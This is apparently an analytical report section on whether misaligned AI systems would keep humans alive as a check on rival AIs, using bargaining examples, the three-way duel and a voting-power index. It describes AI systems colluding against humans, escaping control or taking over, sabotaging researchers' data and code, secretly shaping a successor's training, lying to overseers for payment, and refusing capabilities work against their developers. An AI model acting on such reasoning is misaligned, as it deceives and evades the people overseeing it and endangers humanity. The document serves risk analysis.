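# Whether misaligned AI systems would keep humans as a check on other AI systems

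## The claim and what it assumes

People who discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often picture a single system that acquires unintended goals and takes control from humans. There could also be several such systems, built by different companies or states, each hostile or indifferent to humans and each an obstacle to the others. Some people find hope in this, arguing that an AI system that fears its rivals would have a selfish reason to keep humans alive and leave them some power, because humans can help hold those rivals back. Critics answer that the systems would do better to make a deal that excludes humans, or that the winner would abandon its human helpers once it had beaten its rivals.

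The claim is that some misaligned AI systems would keep humans as a check on rival AIs. A misaligned AI here is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses "misaligned" for goals that conflict with human interests, and argues that systems could learn such goals, and learn to hide them, if companies train them the way they train today's most capable models. Rival AIs are systems whose goals conflict, so that each loses if the other gains control of resources. A check is anything that makes it harder for one AI system to overpower the others, or makes it lose more by doing so.

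### A small example

Suppose there are two misaligned AI systems, A and B, and a human government that still controls an army and an electricity grid. A's goal is to get computing power for an endless series of mathematical proofs. B's goal is to maximise the balance of a trading account. If they fight, a fifth of all resources is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. B is stronger and would win seven times out of ten. If the government sides with A, the odds reverse, but the government asks for a tenth of A's winnings in return. These invented numbers give the following expected shares of all resources.

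| Outcome | A | B | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fight, government stays out | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| Government helps A | 50.4% | 24% | 5.6% |
| A and B divide everything without a fight | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The government is pivotal here because it can make the losing side win by joining it. A gains a lot from the alliance, but B can offer A more than the government can. Even if the government asked for nothing, its help would raise A only to 56%, so B can offer A 60%, keep 40%, and still do far better than it would in a war against both.

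That may be the end of the humans. But if the government then disappears, B can get 56% by attacking, which beats the 40% it agreed to, and A falls back to 24%. So A has a reason to keep the government in existence and able to fight, even though it doesn't care about humans and gives them nothing. This is the simplest version of the claim. It assumes that B will keep its promise only under threat. If A and B could bind themselves to the division, A would no longer have this reason to keep the government. By the same numbers, B has a reason to destroy the government first.

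### Why misaligned systems might be each other's enemies

Something has instrumental value to an agent when the agent wants it only as a means to its other goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) works from the hypothesis that power has instrumental value to almost any capable planner, because more power usually helps a planner get more of whatever it wants. A and B share no final goals, but both could use the same data centres, and either could harm humans without hating them. In the check argument, humans also have instrumental value, as a means of keeping a rival away from those data centres.

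Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system may have other misaligned systems "to contend (or, perhaps, cooperate) with". Much of the dispute depends on whether they would cooperate. Two systems that have both drifted from what their makers wanted may have drifted in different directions, so there is no general reason to expect them to have the same goals. Still, there are reasons to expect some similarity. For example, a commenter called abramdemski pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. The comment appears under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defends his scenario of rapid AI progress against criticism by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain.

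However, similar AI systems don't necessarily share a goal. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith distinguishes systems that cooperate because they want the same outcome from systems that want different outcomes but cooperate because each benefits from a deal. Copies of one model are more likely to be the first kind. But each copy might want power for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist, which would make the copies rivals however similar they are. So abramdemski's point supports the claim that many systems could be misaligned at the same time, but leaves open whether they would be on the same side.

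### Three roles for humans

People who make the argument have different services in mind, and these stand or fall separately.

Humans could strengthen one AI system against another by lending it the armies, power stations and chip factories they own or operate. GideonF, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, suggested that one misaligned system facing two others might accept humanity's help, defeat both, and keep 80% of the reachable universe, whereas a settlement among the three would leave it about a third. He thought this plausible in a range of scenarios but was not sure how well it fitted Kokotajlo's.

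Humans could also be the audience for an informant, an AI system that reveals another's plans or misconduct to them. They would need to understand the report and be able to punish the system it exposes, for instance by switching it off, retraining it or taking away its hardware, but they would not need to be able to win a war. The role matters most as an obstacle to collusion, which is cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the humans who rely on them. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, argued in the same thread that a single faction that sided with humans could report all the others, and asked why misaligned systems would collude with each other rather than with some human group.

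The remaining role is fellow member of a legal order. AI systems that hold property and make contracts may want rules that stop stronger systems from robbing them. If those rules also cover humans, a system that lets a rival rob humans weakens its own protection. The economist Robin Hanson has made an argument of this kind. Humans need very little strength and no secret information for this role, but the rules must be ones that the systems cannot easily change to exclude humans.

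Keeping humans as a check differs from keeping them for labour, for trade or out of kindness, because only the first reason depends on there being a rival AI system. If B vanished, A might still want human workers, buy what humans make and feel some goodwill towards them, but it would no longer want an ally against B or anyone to report B to. The legal scholar Brennan-Marquez, drawing on evolutionary biology and game theory, argues that a misaligned system would most probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. His argument would work about as well with only one AI system in the world, so it does not bear directly on the check claim. The same is true of arguments about kindness, and of replies such as *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which argues that an AI with many humanlike preferences could still cause a catastrophe if it lacked a crucial one.

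The check claim is bolder than these in one respect, because it requires no goodwill. It therefore conflicts with *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that a thousand AI systems with a thousand slightly different odd goals would not help people, and that at least some of the systems must specifically want people to flourish. Defenders of the check claim must deny this, at least while the rivalry lasts. Their denial is coherent, since A in the example wants nothing for humans and still has a reason to keep them. But the page's standard is hard to meet, because flourishing people must be the most efficient way to achieve whatever the AI is trying to do. A reason to keep *some* human force falls well short of that, as A might be content with one obedient garrison.

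### The premises

The argument has six premises.

1. Several AI systems of comparable power exist at the same time.
2. Their goals conflict.
3. None of them can safely win alone.
4. Humans add something that the AI systems cannot supply more cheaply themselves.
5. The AI systems cannot reach a better bargain that leaves humans out.
6. The arrangement outlasts the first victory.

If all six assumptions hold, at least one misaligned system has a lasting selfish reason to keep humans alive and partly in power. That reason alone does not determine how many people it would keep or in what condition.

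The question arises only if several comparable AI systems exist, so the report returns to that assumption below. Whether their goals conflict in practice is partly an empirical matter, and "How present AI systems treat other AI systems" gives the evidence so far.

The premise that no system can safely win alone can hold even if one system would probably win. Carlsmith proposes that a system deciding whether to seize power would weigh its chance of success and four other things: how content it is with not trying, how much it values the prize, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and how bad failure would be. A system with a 90% chance of beating its rival might still look for an ally if losing meant deletion. "When a weaker third party can tip the balance" works out when an ally as weak as humans would make a difference.

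"What humans could do for one AI system against another" covers what humans can offer A and how that compares with the substitutes. A human army is useful to A, but so is a factory that builds A's own robots, and the robots will not later try to switch A off. "Paying AI systems to inform on each other" covers the same question for humans as an audience for informants, including whether human promises of reward are believable.

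The premise about a better bargain is disputed. Carlsmith notes that a deal among systems with different values usually reduces what each of them gets, and that anyone who predicts a joint takeover must explain why the systems chose that deal over one that leaves some humans with a real share of power. He compares this to asking why a large crowd doesn't join in stealing one man's belongings. Law and conscience are part of the answer, but so are the difficulty of organising the crowd, the small share each person would get, and the lack of any reason to target that man. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Davidson under Kokotajlo's post, thought humans were unlikely to credibly offer AI systems a large part of all future resources, even if they could save themselves by doing so.

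AI systems may also have ways of trusting each other that humans lack. One is program equilibrium, a stable outcome in which each agent chooses a program to act for it, and the programs can read each other's code before acting. Another is to build a successor AI together, a new system that acts for all of them. In the example, either method could make the 60–40 division hold without the government. "How AI systems might settle with each other and leave humans out" examines both.

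The final assumption is that the arrangement would hold over time. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. Thane Ruthenis, replying to GideonF, argued that any deal between ordinary humans and a superintelligence has this problem, because humans can neither enforce nor verify its promise, and it would betray them once they were no longer useful. Carlsmith's 2021 report raises a similar doubt about sharing power with misaligned systems, since those with long-term goals would continue to have reasons and opportunities to increase their share. Humans would be secure only in a self-enforcing coalition, an alliance in which no subgroup has both the power and the incentive to expel the rest. "Whether humans would be kept once the rival is beaten" tests this condition, "Law among AI systems as protection for humans"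 covers rules that might supply the missing enforcement, and "Weaker parties between stronger rivals in history and nature" compares actual cases.

The roles depend on these premises to different degrees. As allies, humans are most at risk after the victory, because their usefulness ends with the war. As an audience for informants, they can lose their value earlier, if the systems learn to conspire in ways no human could follow even with an informant's help. Their role as members of a legal order could last longer than either, provided that several systems stay strong enough to need the law.

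### When the question does not arise

If one system can defeat everyone else combined, it doesn't need humans as a check on other AI systems. The usual term for this position is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Humans might survive under such a system for the other reasons, its kindness or their usefulness, but not as a check on rivals that cannot threaten it.

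How likely this is depends on how far the leader pulls ahead. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold increase in computing power, after which the first system to make it finds all the other improvements before anyone else. He doubted that competitors would then stay close in capability. Kokotajlo feared that even a six-month lead could be too much for aligned systems (systems that pursue the goals people intend) trying to catch up with misaligned ones. Davidson thought six months tolerable, because new physical infrastructure takes years to build and a takeover would take years too. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if progress is very fast. He doesn't find it obvious, because somewhat weaker systems would by then have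 reshaped the world and strengthened its defences, and competing projects would be advancing too. This evidence leaves open whether the systems would have comparable power. They need not be equal, because what matters is that the stronger system could still lose, as B could in the example.

The question also does not arise when the supposed rivals are copies that want the same outcome. A thousand copies of A that do not care which of them produces the proofs are one side in the conflict. The number of systems or companies is therefore weak evidence about whether the first two premises hold. The question is much less urgent if one of the strong systems is aligned, since humans would then have an ally that wants them to survive for their own sake.

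Even real rivalry among AI systems would not guarantee humans a role in it. Carlsmith observes in his report that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees still have no power. Humans have fought one another throughout their history but have had little use for chimpanzees as allies.

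## What humans could do for one AI system against another

Humans own the data centres, command the police and the armies, run the courts, and can stop companies from training new AI systems. Each of these powers could help one AI system, A, against another, B. Humans would therefore start from a better position than chimpanzees would in a human war, since chimpanzees control nothing that either side needs. How useful each power is to A depends on what sort of rival B is and on what A could use instead.

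### Chips, power and data centres

An AI system runs on computers, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The people who control these supplies could refuse to sell chips to B, cut off its power, or give A the computing capacity that B wanted. Control over new chips is especially concentrated because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

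This would hurt a rival that rents its hardware or still needs to expand. It would do much less to one that had already spread copies of itself across many countries, and very little to one with its own power stations and chip factories. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks what might follow if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then designed better ones still. AI might stay in the digital world and affect the physical one only through the connections that exist now, or it might run robot factories whose robots could build more factories. As long as AI stays digital, both A and B depend on human technicians. If B gets robot factories, humans can no longer cut off its supply of hardware, and if A gets them, it no longer needs humans to maintain its machines.

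A might not have to wait for robots. It could break into the software that controls a power grid, or hire people who don't know whom they are working for. It would then be able to use human infrastructure without the support of any human government.

### Force and policing

Police and soldiers can search a building, seize the servers in it and arrest the people who work for a rival AI system. This is a serious threat to a rival that hides in rented data centres and relies on human accomplices, but less of a threat to one with its own armed robots.

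The obvious substitute for human soldiers is a robot force that belongs to A. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, lists lethal drones among the weapons that a human-level AI system could use, along with cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Human forces might still have one advantage for a time, because a flaw in the software of A's drones could let B disable them all at once but would not disarm an infantry battalion. A might therefore want to keep some human soldiers as insurance, even after its robots had become better fighters. But B could bribe or deceive the soldiers, and the insurance is only worth having if the soldiers and the drones are unlikely to fail together.

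### Courts and payment

If B breaks a contract with A or steals A's computing time, a court could order B to pay, and a bank could freeze B's account. Payment systems would also let A hire people and buy equipment without seizing anything. AI systems can't do this in their own name today. Salib and Goldstein explain that current law treats them as the property of the companies that make them, and propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. As a stopgap, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold money for an AI system and spend it on that system's interests.

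Courts can restrain a rival that cheats or steals in small ways, but not one that is trying to take everything. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that, even under their own proposal, humans and AI systems could not credibly contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. The same is true of A and B. For smaller disputes, A and B could also use software contracts that move money automatically when some condition is met. These work well for digital money but can't make anyone hand over a building.

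### A third party that neither side controls

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, would both like to limit the size of their data centres, but neither trusts the other's inspectors. Humans could inspect both. They could also hold a deposit from each system and, if one broke the agreement, pay its deposit to the other. These arrangements would restrain A as well as B, so A would want them only if it feared B's growth more than it valued its own.

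The inspectors have to be independent and understand what they are looking at. Conitzer gives reason to doubt both. He describes a judge making a bail decision after an AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to resist a superhuman system's argument that some step is safe. He also imagines AI that understands the world in ways humans can't follow, so that asking for human feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

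Humans could probably still count chips and measure electricity use after they could no longer judge what a program was for. But instruments that A and B had built together might do the counting and measuring with fewer resources, and the systems may have other ways to verify each other's promises (see "How AI systems might settle with each other and leave humans out").

### Stopping the next system

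Governments and companies can also halt the training of a new AI system or refuse to permit it. The rival may therefore be a system that doesn't exist yet, such as B's next version or the replacement that A's own developer is building for A.

Developers have good reason to replace a misaligned system. As Salib and Goldstein put it, a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than one whose goals overlap 80%. Even if A behaves well, its developer will probably stop paying to run it once a better system is available. A could therefore lose everything to a successor before any conflict with B.

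But A might prefer to build its successor itself. People who worry about AI often assume that a capable system would improve itself as soon as it could, for the same reason it would seek power. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, takes this view: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that a better AI system threatens the system that made it for the same reasons it threatens humans.

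In his example, a system that a company trained to make paper clips builds a more capable system and gives it a copy of its own reward function, the formula that scores behaviour during training. If the formula credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the original has created a stronger competitor for metal. Even if both share a single score, training can still leave them with different goals, because a system learns to value things that went along with reward in training, which may not be what its designers rewarded. The original may have come to value *bending* metal into clips, while its successor finds that casting them is faster and comes to value casting. To the original, the successor is then wasting the world's metal, and each has a reason to destroy the other first.

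Salib cites an experiment in which this kind of error occurred. Researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the system still gathered all the keys it could before it opened the last chest.

Two formal papers address whether an AI system could improve itself and keep its goals. Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models the problem economically, but assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by employing other AI systems with narrower goals. Salib thinks this assumption is debatable and tries to do without it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) is more useful here. It studies an agent that optimises imperfectly,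 and concludes that the agent's alignment can decay exponentially as it modifies itself. Earlier theory had shown that a perfect optimiser would preserve its goals if it judged every change to itself by its goals at the time. Incomplete knowledge alone doesn't cause the decay, but imperfect optimisation can. Real systems are imperfect optimisers, so A has some reason for caution, though a theoretical model can't show how fast the decay would be in practice.

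Salib argues that understanding the danger of improving AI is easiest for an AI system, making the improvements is harder, and making the improved system share its goals is hardest. He therefore predicts that a system of roughly human ability would recognize the danger before it could remove it, and that progress would stall at about that level, "at least if AIs have their way". AI systems have shown little reluctance to improve AI so far. When Conitzer asked one to train the largest language model it could from scratch, it did so without further help. He then asked it to improve the result, and it tried many changes, apparently with some success. This is weak evidence against Salib, because the new model was tiny and could not threaten anyone.

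A better objection is that A could become much more capable without putting a successor in charge. It could run on faster processors, train narrow tools, or make copies of itself for a single task and delete them afterwards. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a fairly safe improvement. But he notes that it might require a new chip factory, which humans could notice, and that copies with selfish goals would be competitors. He also thinks the safe improvements would tend to be less dramatic. He may be right, but they could still make A capable enough that it no longer needs human help.

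### Whether A would want human help with this

Even if Salib is right, it follows only that A wants to prevent certain AI systems from being built, and humans may just be an obstacle to that. Salib imagines AI systems that corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware and lead them into dead ends. These systems protect themselves from human developers and don't keep any humans as allies.

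Sabotage is less effective, however, when there are many developers. Salib estimated that several dozen laboratories worldwide could make new breakthroughs in machine learning. A may be able to ruin its own developer's work, but a competitor is then likely to get ahead, and A will face a successor to B instead of its own. A government could openly close all the laboratories in its country, and several governments could do so together. Salib expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans, since they might show each other their code and there may be few of them at first. But an agreement among AI systems doesn't bind people who keep training new ones. Human authority is therefore most useful to A when there are many developers and A has access to only a few of them.

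Reckless systems would strengthen this reason. A might hold back from building a better system because it fears losing its goals, while B doesn't see the danger or doesn't care about keeping its own goals. A would be in trouble if even one such system went ahead.

Redwood Research describes a version of this choice in a fictional example set in 2028. A misaligned system called CoCo-Q is too weak to take over and expects a stronger one, CoCo-R, to replace it. CoCo-Q can still get some of what it wants if CoCo-R happens to share its goals, if CoCo-R later rewards it for its help, or if it secretly shapes CoCo-R's training. All three routes look unpromising because two misaligned systems may well have different goals, CoCo-R can't promise anything before it exists, and CoCo-Q would have to secretly solve an alignment problem that its own developer failed to solve. Humans have the advantage that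 they already exist and can make an offer now, but this advantage shrinks as AI systems take over more of the research and gain more influence over what comes next. "Paying AI systems to inform on each other" covers what humans should offer and whether CoCo-Q could believe them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* estimates a less than 80% chance that there is a large and clearly recognisable range of acceptable deals.

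A reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out that a system facing replacement could lie about how dangerous its successor is, so that humans stop when they don't need to and pay the system too much. Such a warning would be useful to humans only if they could check it.

The successor argument also has some support from people who aren't trying to predict what AI systems will do. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim argues that AI systems should decline to speed up AI progress because their successors may be misaligned with them or under someone else's control. He makes an exception for systems that value acceleration for its own sake. A commenter there recalled a tabletop exercise in which the AI systems, all misaligned, refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. This was role-playing, so it is mainly evidence that the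 reasoning seems natural to people who think about AI risk.

If A learns to give a successor its own goals, it will still want humans to stop B's next system, but it will no longer want them to stop A's. An authority that can stop one can usually stop the other.

### Humans as makers of new rivals

Yudkowsky made a related point in a Twitter exchange with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. He said an AI system wouldn't want humans to build other superintelligences that could compete with it for resources. On this view, the human ability to train AI systems is a reason to get rid of humans. The worry is plausible. Conitzer lists four young companies that work on recursive self-improvement (Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop), and the largest AI companies are pursuing it too.

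D'Angelo replied that it would be much easier to stop humans from building such systems than to exterminate humanity. Another participant answered that with a large enough gap in power, the easiest way to stop an opponent is to destroy it. D'Angelo then compared humans to ants, saying he might kill one that got into his house but wouldn't waste time on all the ants outside.

D'Angelo is right that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require extermination. If the danger comes from people with large data centres and the knowledge to train new systems, A can take away the data centres and leave most people alone. But A would have to keep watching, since people could rebuild the data centres. Humans would survive under permanent restrictions and would lose the power to authorise new systems, which was one of the things they had to offer.

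### When it pays to keep humans

A has a selfish reason to keep humans when

(rise in A's chance of avoiding defeat × what is at stake) + gains from trade > resources humans use + expected harm from humans

The stake is how much more A ends up with if it avoids defeat than if it is defeated. The rise is how much more humans would increase A's chance of avoiding defeat than the best substitute would. If humans would increase that chance by ten percentage points and robots would increase it by nine using the same resources, the rise is one point. "When a weaker third party can tip the balance" examines how large the rise could be for a party as weak as humans.

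Gains from trade are whatever an AI system gets from humans other than help against a rival. Salib and Goldstein think these gains could last a long time, even if AI systems become better than humans at every job, because an AI system's time might be so valuable that it would rather pay humans for simpler work than do it itself. In AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says he assumes that AI goals only partly conflict with ours, which makes trade possible.

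An AI system could also have reasons not to keep humans as a check on a rival. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that a power-seeking AI system would want the property that humans hold and might try to steal it. A system with modest goals would lose little by leaving that property alone. Humans might also harm the system by switching it off, joining its rival, or building a new one to compete with it.

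Suppose that A has 100 at stake, there is no trade, and humans raise A's chance of avoiding defeat by three percentage points. Humans also use resources worth 1 and cause an expected harm of 1.5, equivalent to a 1.5% chance that they make A lose everything. The benefit of 3 exceeds the total loss of 2.5, so A keeps them. If robots later supply two of the three points, the benefit from humans falls to 1 while the loss stays at 2.5, so A no longer keeps them, even though they are no weaker or more hostile than before.

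The table adds two cases with invented numbers.

| Whom A keeps | Protection added | Resources used | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans, no robots | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| All humans, with robots | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| All humans, with robots, AI laboratories closed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| A few thousand technicians under guard, with robots | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.54 |

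Closing the laboratories removes most of the harm, but not quite enough to save humanity. The guarded technicians are worth keeping because they provide more than half of the remaining protection with almost no drawback for A. Even in the first row, where keeping everyone also benefits A, the technicians would be A's best choice if they could provide a fifth of the protection that all humans provide there. The condition can therefore hold for a small group, or for people without freedom, while most humans are worth nothing to A.

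The condition leaves out what A would lose in the process of getting rid of humans, and D'Angelo's ant example is relevant here. If A would lose more than 1.5 in removing everyone in the second row, it would do better to leave them alone. The loss could be large while B is watching for a chance to attack, but it would shrink as A grew stronger.

A benefits from leaving humans free only for some of the services they could provide. Although a technician can keep a power station running under guard, an inspector under A's guard can't reassure B, and a court that A controls can't settle a dispute between A and B. If A wants humans to inspect or judge, it has to leave some of them independent, though one small country might be enough.

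## When a weaker third party can tip the balance

Humans could be far weaker than either A or B and still decide which of them wins, if the two systems are closely matched. In a simple model, strength is a single number, allies add their strengths together, and the stronger side always wins. If A has strength *a*, B has the greater strength *b*, and humans have strength *h*, then humans can decide the winner only if *h* is greater than *b* − *a*.

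For example, suppose AI system A has a strength of 98, AI system B has 100 and humans have 5. A would lose to B on its own, but with the humans it has 103 and wins. Whichever side the humans join wins, even though they hold only about a fortieth of the total strength.

If both AI systems become ten times as strong while humans stay the same, A has 980 and B has 1,000, so the gap grows from 2 to 20. With human help, A reaches 985 and still loses. Humans can no longer tip the balance, even though they are no weaker and the ratio between A and B hasn't changed.

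### When the stronger side can lose

The stronger side in a conflict is rarely certain to win. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and that system A has a strength of 98, system B has 100, and humans have 5. A would win 49.5% of the time alone (98/198) and 50.7% of the time with human help (103/203), so humans add about 1.2 percentage points. If both systems grow tenfold while human strength stays the same, humans add only 0.13 percentage points.

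Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give a formula that covers both assumptions and the cases in between. For a single battle between A and B, it becomes

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + (b/a)^(1/R))

R stands for randomness. When R is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. As R approaches 0, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, and when R is very large, the battle is close to a coin toss. The table applies the formula to invented strengths and gives A's chance of winning without and with human help.

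| Strength of A, B and humans | Stronger side always wins | R = 0.1 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 100, 5 | 0% → 100% | 45.0% → 57.3% | 49.5% → 50.7% |
| 980, 1,000, 5 | 0% → 0% | 45.0% → 46.2% | 49.5% → 49.6% |
| 50, 100, 5 | 0% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 33.3% → 35.5% |

Human help makes the most difference when strength decides nearly everything and the rivals are almost equal. Being closely matched matters less when luck plays a larger part. In the last column, humans even add more when A has half of B's strength than when A nearly equals B.

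A may know that the stronger side will win without knowing which side that is, and this uncertainty has much the same effect as luck. If A thinks B's lead could be anything from −20 to 20, with every value equally likely, human help worth 5 changes the result in one case in eight. If the range also grows tenfold, this falls to one case in eighty.

In the earlier example, humans had to give A at least 2.5 points of protection to make up for the resources they used and the harm they might do, so a gain of 1.2 points would not be enough. But humans might also join B, which would cut A's chance to 98 in 203. A's chance is therefore almost 2.5 points higher with humans as allies than with humans as enemies. However, A could also stop humans from joining B by destroying them, so only half of that difference is a reason to keep them.

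### What AI growth does to human leverage

Human help that adds a tenth as much to A's chance of winning may still be worth more than a tenth as much to A, because the resources at stake may have grown tenfold too. The land and energy that humans use would then be a smaller share of those resources. However, A can replace humans more easily once it is stronger. At strength 98, it must grow by about 5% to match what humans offer, compared with about half a percent at strength 980.

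Growth doesn't have to widen the gap between rival AI systems. If A and B copy each other's improvements and reach strengths of 998 and 1,000, humans with strength 5 can still tip the balance. Humans may also become stronger, for example if they keep control of AI tools that work for them. They only need to keep pace with the difference between the rivals, which is much easier than keeping pace with the rivals themselves. But the difference is also much harder to predict than either rival's strength, since a small change in either system can eliminate or double it.

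Some kinds of strength don't add up in this way. If a government could destroy B's data centres with nuclear missiles, B would have to take the threat seriously even if B were a thousand times stronger than A. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use two nuclear-armed countries as their example of a stable peace, because each knows that an attack could lead to its own destruction. They say the peace is in danger if one side finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty, and they doubt that humans could keep such a balance with sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI systems.

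A's human allies, unlike A itself, are also vulnerable to disease. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that secretly prepares a lethal, highly contagious virus. They say societies would need months or years to make and distribute a vaccine, even with help from friendly AI. B might find it easier to kill the humans with such a virus than to become strong enough to beat them and A together.

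### Why the number of rivals matters

With more than two AI systems, the balance depends on which of them side together. The Shapley–Shubik power index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 to study voting in committees, measures how often each member would be pivotal. If members join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose weight first brings the coalition's total up to what it needs to win. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

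Suppose humans have weight 1, each of two AI systems has weight 3, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of the total. The total is 7, so a coalition needs at least 4. No member has that much alone, but any two together do. The second to join is therefore always pivotal, and humans are second in a third of the possible orders of joining. Their index is 1/3, the same as that of an AI system with three times their weight.

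Adding a third AI system reduces the human index to zero. The total is now 10 and a coalition needs 6, so humans would be pivotal only if the members before them had exactly 5, which is impossible because each AI system has a weight of 3. With a fourth AI system, the total is 13 and a coalition needs 7. Humans are then pivotal only when they come third of the five members, so their index is 1/5.

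| Number of AI systems | Weight needed to win | Index of humans | Index of each AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 7 of 13 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 9 of 16 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 10 of 19 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

An even number of equal systems can split into two equal camps, and then even a tiny third party decides the outcome. With an odd number, one camp always leads by at least 3, which is more than humans can make up. Human influence can therefore vanish or return when a single AI system is built, destroyed or merged with another, even though nothing about humans has changed.

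Humans can still tip the balance when there are three AI systems. If the systems had weights of 5, 3 and 2, the two smaller ones together would exactly balance the largest, and the human index would be 1/6, the same as that of the system with weight 3.

The index treats every order as equally likely, which is doubtful for AI systems. Two systems from the same company might nearly always side together, and would then act as one member with their combined weight. The index also doesn't show which partner A should choose. With two AI systems, A and B, humans are only as useful to A as B is, because A can win by joining with either.

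### The three-way duel

Humans might do better to stay out of the fight. Mathematicians have studied this possibility in a duel among three people, sometimes called a truel, in which everyone knows how accurately the others shoot. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces the truel to a problem that Kinnaird posed in 1946.

Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* works through a classical version of the three-person duel before turning to quantum games. Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob hits two-thirds of the time, and Charles never misses. They take turns firing in that order until one is left. They have unlimited ammunition and may miss on purpose.

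Alice should fire into the air. If she kills Bob, Charles will kill her with the next shot. If she kills Charles, Bob gets the first shot at her. If she hits nobody, Bob fires at Charles, the opponent he would least like to face alone. Two times out of three he hits, and Alice then has the first shot in a duel with Bob, which she wins with a probability of 3/7. Otherwise Charles kills Bob, and Alice has a single shot at Charles, with a one-third chance of hitting him. Her overall chance is

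2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or about 40%. Bob's chance is 24/63 and Charles's is only 14/63, although he is a perfect shot. If Alice had fired at Charles first, her chance would have been 59/189, or 31%. Firing at Bob would have reduced it to 50/189, or 26%.

Alice gets part of her advantage from shooting first, but the weakest player can have an advantage even without going first. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral study a version in which the next shooter is chosen at random. Players who hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time survive with probabilities of 29%, 35% and 36%, so the least accurate player is the most likely to survive. This happens because each player aims at the stronger of the other two, which makes the best shot the target of both opponents. The weakest player's advantage depends on the other two seeing each other as the greater threat. If all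 three chose their targets at random, their chances of survival would be proportional to their accuracy.

The duel is closest to the check claim when all three players are perfect shots. Whoever kills one opponent becomes the target of the other, so nobody wants to shoot first, and with unlimited rounds all three survive. Flitney and Abbott call this a paradoxical stalemate. It wouldn't work if Alice couldn't hurt anyone. Similarly, humans would have to be able to destroy the winner of a fight between A and B, which would be hard for a party that is kept because it is weak.

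Alice's accuracy of one in three also overstates how capable humans would be beside superhuman AI. If she hit one shot in twenty and everything else stayed the same, her chance of survival would fall from 40% to about 6.5%. Her weakness keeps her from being the first target, but she still has to win a duel afterwards. Amengual and Toral found that the best shots usually won most often over many random-order truels with players of all abilities, so the weakest player's success depends on the particular mix of abilities.

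The rules also leave out alliances. Bob and Charles can't agree to shoot Alice first and fight each other later, and Alice can't offer her shots to Bob in return for protection. The winner of a fight doesn't grow stronger either, whereas an AI system would if it took over its rival's data centres. Amengual and Toral partly model this growth in a variant where players try to convert each other to an opinion, and everyone who changes sides goes on to spread the new opinion. With the same abilities of 100%, 80% and 50%, the strongest opinion wins 38.6% of the time and the weakest only 23.4%. Being the weakest is much less of an advantage if victory brings recruits or hardware.

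What Alice should do also conflicts with what A wants. A wants help against B, but humans who follow Alice's strategy give none until A or B has lost, and by then A has either won without them or disappeared.

### Coalitions of three people

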